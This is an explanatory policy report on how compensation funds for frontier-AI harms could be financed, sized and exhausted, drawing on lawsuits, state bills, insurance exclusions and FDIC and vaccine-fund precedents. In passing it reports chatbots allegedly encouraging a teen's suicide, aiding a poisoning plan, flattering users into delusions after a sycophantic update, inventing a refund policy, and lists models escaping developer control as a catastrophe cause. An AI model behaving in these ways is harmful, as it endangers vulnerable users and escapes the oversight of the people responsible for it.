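# Compensation funds for frontier AI harms: how they could be financed, protected and exhausted

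## What a compensation fund is and why one is proposed for frontier AI

A compensation fund is a pool of money that pays people who have suffered a particular kind of injury. Companies whose business creates the risk, or their customers, pay into the pool. An injured person claims from it instead of having to collect from the company that caused the harm. Such funds exist for vaccine injuries, medical injuries, wildfire damage and miners' lung disease. Several proposals would extend the idea to frontier AI, though as of early December 2026 no such fund appears to be operating.

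Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators need a more precise definition and usually base it on computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill better known as SB 3444, covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) as a template for state laws. The ARCH Act uses the same operation threshold and adds a test of what the model can do.

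Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, a claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant who caused the harm has to pay even if they took reasonable care.

A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit against one company can collect only from that company and its insurer. The same is true of class settlements, even very large ones. A pooled compensation fund pays every claim with money from many contributors, so a claimant can still be paid after the responsible company has gone out of business. Some funds still require proof of fault, and some allow claimants to sue as well.

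Insurance also pools money, but through private contracts. An insurer chooses its customers, prices each one's risk, caps its payouts at a policy limit and may decline to renew. A statutory fund generally has to accept every company the law covers, and its levy is often calculated by a simple formula based on revenue or sales. The fund also exists for the people those companies injure, whereas a liability policy protects the company that bought it.

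### One dollar through a fund

A law could require AI developers to pay a levy into a compensation fund. Collecting the levy before anyone has been hurt is called pre-funding. The fund's managers commonly invest the money in government bonds, because they may have to sell at short notice. They count it towards the reserve, the money they hold against claims people have already made and claims they expect later. The right size for the reserve depends heavily on the kind of harm.

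When a claim arrives, an administrator, or in some schemes a court, checks that the fund covers this kind of injury and that a contributor's product caused it. The second check could be hard with AI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. The company answered that his misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A fund would face the same dispute unless its rules settled it in advance.

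If a claim succeeds, the fund makes an award but may pay it out slowly. A child with a severe brain injury needs care for decades, so an award made in 2027 can tie up money until the 2080s.

A fund can build a surplus, meaning assets beyond what its current estimates call for, if claims come in below the estimate or its investments do well. Contributors then want the levy cut, and claimants want bigger awards. A government short of cash may want to use the money for something else, which is called diversion.

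The opposite problem is depletion, when the fund cannot pay all valid claims in full and on time. A fund with $600 million facing $1 billion in valid claims can pay each claimant 60% of what they are owed, which is called pro-rating, or it can delay payment. It can also collect more money from its contributors through a post-event assessment, if the law allows this and the contributors are still solvent. Or it can call on a backstop, which is a promise, usually from a government, to pay losses above what the fund and its contributors cover.

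### The judgment-proof problem

The main argument for collecting money early is that injured people can already sue, but the company they sue may be unable to pay them in full. A court can order a company to pay any sum, but the payments stop when its assets run out, and shareholders ordinarily owe nothing beyond what they invested. Economists call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay the full damages it owes.

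A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause leaves victims undercompensated and has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million a year because it cannot lose more than it has. A safety measure that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million a year in expected harm, so it is well worth buying for society. But it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $5 million a year, so on financial grounds alone the developer would turn it down. If the disaster then happened, victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses. A stricter liability rule would not change these figures, because they already assume that the developer pays everything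 it has.

How well this describes the leading AI companies depends on the size of the harm. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* describes a US Senate bill that would take half the stock of the leading AI firms to create a public fund worth about $7 trillion. That estimate values the firms at roughly $14 trillion in total, and companies of that size could pay a wrongful-death verdict many times over. But share prices depend on expected profits, so a company whose model had just killed thousands of people would probably lose much of its value just when claimants needed the money, and could raise cash only on terrible terms. Smaller developers, including those that build on someone else's openly released model, have fewer assets to begin with.

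Pre-funding is more certain to help victims than to improve developers' incentives, because the money is available even if the developer goes out of business. But under a flat levy, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one, and rivals pay part of the careless developer's claims. Unless the levy rises with risk, or the fund can recover its payments from the company at fault, pooling could give developers even less reason to be careful.

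### Insurers' AI exclusions

For car drivers, the usual answer to the judgment-proof problem is compulsory insurance, but insurers have so far been moving away from covering AI. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies by April 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. The wording can be very broad. W.R. Berkley, for example, proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could void a business's cover.

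Still, an insurer may never use an approved filing, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the one it obtained. The gaps in coverage are also uneven. CSIS reproduces a grid of 14 AI risks against eight lines of corporate insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded and nine more are limited. For now, bodily injury and physical damage from defective AI are among the few that remain covered, under product and general liability policies.

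Those policies mostly belong to businesses that use AI. Developers face a different shortage, since few insurers will sell them enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly looked at setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. A captive can set cash aside and may buy some reinsurance, but most of the money behind it still comes from the parent.

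Insurers are cautious largely because losses from AI could be correlated. Pooling works when losses are roughly independent, so that customers don't all have a bad year at the same time. A single defect in a widely used model could injure the customers of thousands of unrelated businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described the fear as one mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A fund with a handful of AI developers as contributors would have the same problem, but worse, because the event that caused the claims might also ruin the largest contributor.

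Contracts shift some of the risk from developers to their business customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the previous twelve months' fees. Someone outside the contract who is injured by the system can still sue OpenAI. But they may well sue the small firm that deployed the model, and that firm could have few assets, an insurance policy that excludes AI and little recourse against OpenAI.

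### The claims people are bringing now

Most existing injury suits are against OpenAI. On September 4, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that the company faced more than 50, all alleging that extensive use of ChatGPT led to psychological harm, physical injury or death. The plaintiffs include parents of teenagers who died by suicide and the widow of a man shot dead at Florida State University.

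*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 later complaints, from October 13 and 14. Four came from individuals alleging harm, including a husband who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Another was a proposed class action over children's data. State attorneys general filed the other eight, which mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, so they don't belong in a count of injury claims.

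One shooting accounts for most of the total. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier for content about gun violence. The company closed the account without telling the police, and the shooter opened another. Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued on September 2, as NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reports. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended a police referral and that its public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that the decision was made this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police.

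The province then filed its own suit on September 21, seeking among other things the cost of a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The federal and provincial governments have each committed $100 million to the rebuilding, according to the complaint as reported in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Nobody yet knows what these cases are worth. In April, a lawyer for the families said they would ask a jury for "at least a billion dollars", according to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge survivors join 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI*. This is a plaintiff's opening figure, but it is more than three times OpenAI's reported insurance. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where damages would likely be much smaller, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school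 shooting*. The parties have not settled, and The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier accused the company of walking away from mediation. The litigation has since moved on to evidence, and on December 3 a federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

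A fund's managers would want to treat suits like these as routine claims, meaning separate injuries that arrive in numbers steady enough to forecast. The suicide and delusion cases may come to fit that description, but the 37 private suits from one attack in one town show that even today's claims can arrive many at once.

### Where lawmakers draw the line for catastrophe

Catastrophic claims are very large losses from one rare event or one shared cause. Several recent texts set numerical thresholds for such losses, but for different purposes. SB 3444 would have used its threshold to shield developers. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress uses one to decide when the government may block a model, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the ARCH Act uses its threshold to decide when victims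 can recover compensation.

| Text | People | Damage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (Illinois General Assembly) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion, to property | No liability if the developer was not reckless, meant no harm and published safety documents |
| Anthropic's draft (Baker Botts) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | The Commerce Department may ask a federal judge to halt the model |
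| ARCH Act (Future of Life Institute) | 100 or more dead, or 500 or more with substantial injury or illness | More than $1 billion, to property, within twelve months | The developer is strictly liable |

The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people and wounded 27, falls below all of these casualty thresholds. According to Baker Botts, no incident that the leading labs have disclosed has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Anyone pricing a levy for catastrophic claims would therefore have no past AI catastrophe to base it on.

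The texts also differ on which causes count. SB 3444 counts only harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Anthropic's draft is limited to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The ARCH Act has no such list. It includes significant disruption of critical infrastructure at any dollar value, and it adds up deaths across all of one developer's models over twelve months. Under that bill, a hundred unconnected deaths in a year would legally count as a catastrophe, even without a single large disaster.

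OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The bill stalled, and its last recorded action was a return to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, according to both the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) and the tracking service BillTrack50.

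Illinois instead passed SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. The governor signed it on July 6, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. The law gives injured people no new way to get compensation. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $3 million, but an amendment made clear that private citizens gain no right to sue, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

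The ARCH Act is far more generous to victims on paper. It declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, so claimants need not prove fault. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own, or use contracts to shift this liability onto their customers. Liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the developers that contributed to the model, and that developer must then seek shares from the others. This helps victims when one developer is insolvent and another is not.

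The Future of Life Institute's bill does not require a developer to carry insurance, pay into a fund or prove that it could pay. Its findings describe harm too large for any victim, deployer or downstream provider to absorb or insure against, but do not address whether the developer could absorb it. Under the bill, the $10 billion developer in the earlier example would owe the full $100 billion, but its victims would still have only $10 billion to divide unless a richer developer had also contributed to the model.

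The current federal debate relies on liability and has the same gap. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules, although it remains unsettled whether developers or users would have to pay. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), but claimants could still recover only as much as the defendant can pay.

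### Funds in the news, and what an AI compensation fund would have to settle

Two recent plans are described as funds, but neither looks like a compensation fund. Senator Sanders's bill would pay Americans generally an annual dividend, which he puts at more than $1,000, whether or not AI had harmed them. Anthropic has announced a fund "dedicated expressly to the public good" (quoted in The New York Sun's *Anthropic Announces Fund for Public Good*), which is a much broader purpose than paying claimants. No bill, settlement or company plan to create a pooled fund for people injured by AI seems to have surfaced by early December 2026.

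Designers of a compensation fund for frontier AI would have to decide how much money it should hold and whether to collect it before or after a harm occurs. They would also need to understand what happens to money that sits unspent for years while contributors and legislators can see it, and why a rare disaster strains a fund that handles ordinary injury claims well. Funds in other fields have a long and mixed record on these questions.

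## How much money a fund needs for routine claims and for rare disasters

A compensation fund that expects to pay out $1 billion a year may need to hold only a little more than $1 billion, or it may need $100 billion, depending on whether claims arrive steadily or all at once. In a hypothetical example, Fund A pays about 10,000 routine claims a year, averaging $100,000 each. Fund B covers one kind of catastrophe, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year and would cost $100 billion. Both funds therefore expect claims of $1 billion a year on average, and both collect exactly that much from their contributors. For simplicity, the example initially assumes that neither fund earns interest.

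### Ten thousand small claims and one enormous one

Many of Fund A's claimants receive a few thousand dollars, and a few receive more than a million. This example assumes that the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual awards stray from the average, is $200,000. The yearly total is much steadier in proportion to its size, because high and low awards largely cancel out. If the claims are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of claims. For 10,000 claims, it is √10,000 × $200,000 = $20 million, or 2% of the expected $1 billion. If the number of claims also varies at random, it rises to about $22 million.

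Insurance regulators typically require enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). For a total made up of many independent claims, that means holding expected claims plus about 2.6 standard deviations. By this standard, Fund A would need roughly $1.06 billion.

In practice Fund A's balance would be larger, because awards take time to pay. If the average dollar leaves the fund five years after it came in, the fund will hold about $5 billion and owe nearly all of it. Anyone who compared that balance with the $1 billion the fund pays out each year could easily mistake it for a surplus.

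Fund B cannot budget for a steady annual total, because its claims in any year are either zero or $100 billion. Their standard deviation is about $10 billion, ten times the average.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Standard deviation | about $22 million | about $10 billion |
| Claims in a typical year | about $1 billion | nothing |
| Money needed for a 1-in-200 year | about $1.06 billion | $100 billion |
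| Chance of 20 years without a claim | practically zero | 82% |

The 1-in-200 standard is poorly suited to Fund B. If the yearly chance of disaster were 0.4% instead of 1%, the fund would have no claims in 99.6% of years, so it could meet the standard with no money. To ensure that victims of such a disaster were paid, a legislature would have to base the fund's target on the size of the disaster.

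### Twenty quiet years

Without interest, Fund B needs 100 years to save $100 billion. The chance that the disaster happens before then is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the money earned 3% a year above inflation, the fund would reach $100 billion in 47 years, and the chance of the disaster happening before then would fall to 38%.

For much of that time, the fund will probably seem to have too much money. The chance of no claim in the first 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If there were none, Fund B would hold $20 billion by then, enough for 20 years of expected claims, and its contributors would have an obvious case for a lower levy. But if the disaster happened then, the fund could pay only 20% of victims' claims.

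Twenty years without a disaster would also be poor evidence that the risk is low. The probability of such a period is 98% if the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%, not very different from the 82% if the chance is 1%. Even at a yearly chance of 5%, it is 36%. For a $100 billion disaster, the levy needed to match expected claims would be $100 million a year at a 0.1% chance and $5 billion a year at 5%, and 20 years without a disaster would not rule out either figure.

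### When nobody knows how big the disaster will be

Fund B's managers know what their disaster will cost, but real catastrophes vary in size, and the largest can account for much of the total damage. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss counted and α is the tail exponent. The lower the exponent, the more slowly this chance falls as losses get larger, and the heavier the tail.

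Suppose that catastrophes start at $1 billion. The mean loss is αm/(α − 1), and the loss that only one catastrophe in 200 exceeds (the 99.5th percentile) is m × 200^(1/α). A modest change in the exponent has these effects:

| Loss per catastrophe | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $1.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Mean | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| 99.5th percentile | about $34 billion | about $124 billion |
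| Share of expected cost from the worst 1 in 200 | 17% | 62% |

The median hardly changes between columns, so someone who had seen a few typical catastrophes could not tell which column applied. The standard error of an estimated exponent α is roughly α/√n, where n is the number of events on record. With ten catastrophes and an exponent of 1.5, the standard error would be almost 0.5, which is more than the gap between 1.5 and 1.1. Distinguishing those two exponents with any confidence would take about 50 catastrophes, and AI has so far caused none on this scale.

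Heavy-tailed losses also make pooling less effective. Pooling 10,000 independent claims like Fund A's makes the average claim about 100 times steadier, but pooling 10,000 independent Pareto losses with an exponent of 1.1 makes the average only a little over twice as steady. If the exponent is 1 or below, the mean is infinite and no levy is large enough to cover the expected losses.

We can only guess whether AI losses follow such a curve, but Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is thickening. They contrast the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025 and 2026, each of which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. By their rough index, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but use grew so fast that incidents still roughly doubled each year. They consider the data too noisy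 for strong conclusions. If Fund A's claims also doubled every year, a levy based on the previous year's claims would raise only half of what the fund needed, an error far larger than its 2% random variation.

A legal cap on what the fund pays per event makes the estimated mean payment much less sensitive to the exponent. With a cap of $100 billion, the mean is $2.8 billion for an exponent of 1.5 and $4.7 billion for 1.1, compared with $3 billion and $11 billion without a cap. But somebody else bears the losses above the cap, which could be immense. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related cost of COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion, and an AI-assisted bioweapon attack is one of the scenarios they worry about.

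### Paying for the gap

Suppose Fund B's disaster happens after ten years, when the fund has $10 billion and is $90 billion short. Private insurance is unlikely to cover the difference, since Trout and colleagues expect insurers to offer virtually no coverage for AI catastrophes above $50 billion. The fund's designers could ask for more money at the start or arrange to raise it after a disaster.

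A payment of $100 billion on the first day would close the gap, but it would tie up that capital for a disaster that will probably not happen for decades. If the contributors could earn 10% on the money in their own businesses and the fund earns 4% on government bonds, the difference costs them $6 billion a year, six times the expected claims. Smaller developers could not raise their share. Paying $10 billion a year for ten years would be easier, but it would leave roughly a 10% chance that the disaster happens before the fund is full.

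Borrowing costs little until the fund needs the money. A $90 billion loan at 5%, repaid in equal installments over 20 years, then costs about $7.2 billion a year, or $144 billion in total. Contributors would owe this on top of the ordinary $1 billion levy, which has to continue because there is an 18% chance of a second disaster before they repay the loan. Companies founded after the first disaster would also be paying for it. The 5% rate is probably optimistic, because the fund's only income would be a levy on an industry that had just caused $100 billion of harm. Lenders might want a government guarantee.

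A post-event assessment, which charges contributors after a disaster, avoids the interest. With ten equal contributors, each would owe $9 billion, or $10 billion if the company responsible had gone bankrupt and nine were left. On average this costs contributors no more than a levy, since a 1% chance each year of paying $100 billion also works out to $1 billion a year. Companies may prefer it because they keep the use of their money in the meantime. But victims would depend on what the remaining companies could pay in the industry's worst year, so the judgment-proof problem would apply to the industry as a whole. A developer that shut down before the disaster might pay nothing.

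### The 2% goal in US deposit insurance

Bank failures pose a similar problem, but the people setting the fund's target size have decades of losses to study. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges American banks a quarterly assessment and repays depositors when a bank fails, normally up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. It measures its fund by the reserve ratio, which is the fund's balance divided by the estimated deposits it insures. In the first quarter of 2026 the balance was $157.5 billion and the ratio was 1.43% (ABA Banking Journal, *Quarterly Banking Profile*, 2026). By the third quarter the ratio had reached 1.50% (Foster, *FDIC says insured banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter*).

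The law sets a minimum of 1.35%, and the FDIC has a long-term goal of 2%, which would have meant a fund of about $220 billion at the first quarter's level of deposits. The 2% goal comes from a 2010 staff analysis described in *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*, a staff memo to the FDIC's board (Felton, 2025). The staff used the fund's losses and simulated income from 1950 onwards to estimate how large it needed to be before each banking crisis to stay above zero without raising assessments during the crisis. They estimated that it needed about 2% before the 2008 crisis and more than 2.25% before the crisis of the late 1980s. Felton treats 2% as a minimum, and the fund has never reached it.

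The record of the FDIC's deposit insurance fund is much like Fund B's. From 2016 to 2022, about three banks failed each year, at an average yearly cost to the fund of $172 million. In 2023, five banks failed at an estimated cost of $18.8 billion, more than 100 times as much. That estimate excludes the cost of protecting depositors above the insurance limit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. The FDIC is recovering that cost through a post-event assessment on certain banks, which its board voted to lower in December 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC board adopts measures on agency budget, special assessment, bank branches* (2025).

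The FDIC's fund was at its worst after the 2008 crisis, with a balance of about $21 billion below zero at the end of 2009. It still had cash, because the balance falls as soon as the FDIC records an expected loss, often long before it pays the money out. But the agency needed more cash to deal with failing banks. Instead of borrowing from the Treasury, it made banks pay about three years of assessments in advance, which raised roughly $46 billion. This did not immediately raise the balance, because the FDIC counted the money as income only as each quarter's assessment fell due.

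The negative balance partly reflected expected losses that never happened. Between early 2008 and early 2010, the FDIC set aside $102.6 billion for losses, but the banks that failed from 2008 to 2013 cost it about $69 billion, according to *Is the FDIC's 2% Designated Reserve Ratio still the right target?* (Mitchell and Kleinpaste, 2026). Mitchell and Kleinpaste write for the American Bankers Association, whose members pay the assessments, though Mitchell used to run the FDIC division that produces the reserve analysis. They want the agency to redo its simulation with the actual losses, which might justify a lower target, and to account for the stricter capital rules banks now face.

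Their figures show that estimates made during a disaster can be far too high, but a fund has to act on the estimates it has at the time. Mitchell and Kleinpaste acknowledge that the final losses also reflect an economic recovery and rescue decisions that nobody could count on in 2009. An AI fund that reserved only enough to cover the final losses from past disasters would be assuming similar luck next time.

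Banks asked to pay less before the fund had reached its goal. In June 2026, when the ratio was 1.43%, the FDIC's chair announced plans to reduce assessments, saying that they "take funds away from lending and investing in the real economy". *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the chair kept the 2% goal but accepted that the fund would take longer to reach it. The formal proposal would cut the industry's yearly bill by $4 billion, or roughly a third, according to *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts* (Hill, 2026).

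An AI fund could copy the FDIC's method only in part, because the method needs a loss history that includes a few crises and a measure of exposure to use as the denominator. Even the banks' denominator is in dispute. *Rethinking the reserve ratio* (Mitchell and Kleinpaste, 2026) points out that assessments depend on a bank's assets minus its tangible equity, while the reserve ratio depends on insured deposits, and the two can grow at different speeds. Insured deposits at least limit what the fund could owe, but AI has no similar measure. Revenue is easy to audit but may have little to do with danger, and a model that people download and run themselves may earn its developer nothing. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers track how much customers use AI, which is closer to the risk but is still a poor guide to how bad the worst case could be.

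### A few contributors, exposed to the same event

The FDIC's 2009 prepayment worked because thousands of banks were still in business and could pay. Even after years of mergers, the FDIC still insures 4,205 institutions. An AI fund would rely on far fewer contributors. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

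Suppose the three have equal shares of that 80%, and the fund charges by revenue, which follows deployments. If one of them causes a disaster and goes bankrupt, the fund loses about 27% of its income. If frightened customers then halve their spending with every other developer, the fund is left with about 37% of its planned income, just when it needs to collect a large assessment.

The companies could also fail together for reasons that have little to do with claims. Trout and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI investment is a bubble that a disaster, a regulatory shock or disappointing profits could burst. A fund that has already collected its money and keeps it in government bonds has some protection, but one that relies on collecting from the companies after a disaster has almost none. California's wildfire fund, which a single fire could exhaust, also depends on a few companies,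 but their customers have to keep buying electricity after a fire. AI companies' customers may be freer to leave.

Concentration also makes claims less independent, and Fund A was easy to finance because its claims were independent. If every pair of claims has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the yearly total rises from $20 million to about $200 million, or 20% of expected claims. Adding more claims does not lower that percentage much, because they are all exposed to the same risk.

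Claims could be correlated because many people use the same version of a model. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and withdrew the update a week later after many users found it sycophantic, for example because it reinforced delusions. Everyone using that version was exposed in the same week. A court ruling that expanded developers' liability could also raise the value of thousands of otherwise unrelated claims at once.

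Trout and colleagues also give reasons why the correlation may be lower than it looks. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from a rival provider, and companies can often patch a flaw quickly. These measures help most with outages and security holes, and less when someone has already acted on a chatbot's advice.

### A million claimants at once

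Fund A handles about 40 claims each working day. If claims from Fund B's $100 billion disaster also average $100,000, there would be a million of them. Processing them at Fund A's pace would take 100 years. Fund B therefore needs a way to hire and train thousands of people at short notice, even though it would have no work for them most of the time.

The order of payment also starts to matter. With $20 billion, Fund B could pay the first 200,000 people in full and leave the other 800,000 with nothing. Paying everyone the same fraction of their claim is fairer, but the administrator has to know the total claimed before working out that fraction, which may take years. People have hospital bills in the meantime, so a fund would probably make a small interim payment to everyone and hold back the rest.

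Deciding how much money to hold back is harder when injuries can appear years later. International nuclear law suggests how long the delay could be. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on compensation for nuclear accidents, victims generally have ten years to claim for property damage, and a later protocol allows 30 years for personal injury because radiation can take so long to cause disease. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) expects delayed harm from AI as well, and thinks it could be harder to trace. A fund that pays early claimants generously may have nothing left for someone who falls ill in year 25, but if it keeps a third of its money for late claims, those claims may never come.

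Disputes over causation affect the two funds differently. If half of Fund A's claimants cannot prove that an AI system caused their injury, the fund pays about half of them and adjusts its levy. Fund B's claims all come from one event, so a single finding on causation may decide whether it owes $100 billion or nothing. That finding could be hard to get right. According to Trout and colleagues, investigators may have to reconstruct an agent's inputs, outputs and use of other software, and rerun prompts to see whether the fault lay in the underlying model or in what another company built on it. Some of the evidence may be on an outside web page that has since changed. Fund B's rules would need to specify in advance who decides causation and whether victims receive anything while they wait.

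Many of those victims could live abroad. Tran points out that countries differ in which law applies, how much an injury is worth and how well their courts and insurers work. Fund A can treat a foreign claim as an exception, much as a California court is now being asked to handle claims from British Columbia families. After a disaster in 50 countries, Fund B would have to choose between one scale of awards for everybody and different amounts for the same injury. Restricting the fund to residents of the country that set it up would make it cheaper but leave out most victims. The international vaccine program COVAX set a precedent for broader coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a no-fault scheme that paid for injuries across many countries, including some with weak courts.

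Following the political scientist Louis Pauly, Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how much time there is to respond. This classification helps to explain why no single fund design suits all of these cases. Simple risks with a short horizon have identifiable victims and measurable losses, and ordinary insurance handles them well. Nuclear accidents are also simple in this sense, since the operator and the place are known, but their effects last for decades. Financial crises are complex and need a response within days, while environmental decline is complex and slow.

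Most of Fund A's claims are simple, short-term risks, except for injuries that need lifelong care. An AI-enabled attack on power grids would be more like a financial crisis, when cash is needed first, and a government can usually raise it faster than a fund can sell assets and verify claims. Tran argues that AI does not fit any one category, because developers build the same underlying model into medical, financial and military systems.

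The classification leaves out the size and frequency of losses, though, which a fund needs to know to set its levy. A nuclear meltdown and a car crash can both count as simple, but the meltdown could bankrupt an insurer. The classification also doesn't cover what happens when one fund takes on several kinds of risk.

Suppose Fund A holds $5 billion, all of it owed to injured people, and shares an account with Fund B, which has saved $20 billion when the disaster it covers causes $100 billion in claims. The combined fund has $25 billion to meet $105 billion in claims. If it pays the same share of every claim, the disaster's victims get 24 cents on the dollar instead of 20, and Fund A's claimants, whose awards had been fully covered, lose 76% of what they were owed. Keeping the accounts legally separate would prevent this.

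## The US vaccine injury fund: steady claims and a growing balance

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) closely resembles the hypothetical fund for routine claims. It has received petitions every year since 1988, its yearly costs are fairly predictable, and it holds about $4.7 billion.

In the late 1970s and 1980s, sensational television programs about vaccine injuries alarmed parents, and growing numbers of families sued doctors and manufacturers. Some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research group KFF. Congress responded to the lawsuits with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the program and gave families a way to be paid without proving that anyone had been careless. In return, the act shielded manufacturers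 from most lawsuits.

### From petition to award

A claimant files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) review the medical records, and one of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decides the case.

The outcome of a claim often depends on the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine and sets how soon after vaccination the first symptom must appear. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, must begin within four hours. If a claimant's injury matches the Table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Someone whose injury isn't on the Table must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, usually with medical records and expert witnesses.

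About 60% of compensation comes from negotiated settlements in which HHS has not concluded that a vaccine caused the injury, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the part of HHS that runs the program.

An award can cover medical expenses, lost wages and lawyers' fees, with no limit on the total. But the law caps payment for pain and suffering at $250,000 and sets the death benefit at the same amount (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). The fund pays claimants' lawyers separately, usually even when the claim fails, and the lawyers may not take a share of the award.

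Claimants who lose or reject the award may still be able to sue the manufacturer, with some restrictions. Some lawyers prefer to leave the program before it reaches a decision. WUSF's *Teen never got his day in vaccine court* (2026) describes the case of Keithron Thomas, who developed lasting arm and shoulder pain after a vaccination at age 11. His mother filed a petition in 2022. Several months later her lawyer, Andrew Downing, who now advises Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told her it was time to opt out and sue the drugmaker. She refused, he withdrew, and the program eventually dismissed the case. The family received nothing, while the government paid Downing $445 an hour.

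### Seventy-five cents per disease

Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot carries a tax of $2.25. Congress has not changed the rate since 1997, and inflation has cut its value by about half.

The table below combines the Treasury's accounts, *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024), with KFF's figures for the following year. The government's fiscal year ends on September 30.

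| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine tax | $242 million | $131 million |
| Interest | $156 million | $169 million |
| Spending, after refunds | about $243 million | about $251 million |
| Balance at year end | $4.61 billion | $4.66 billion |

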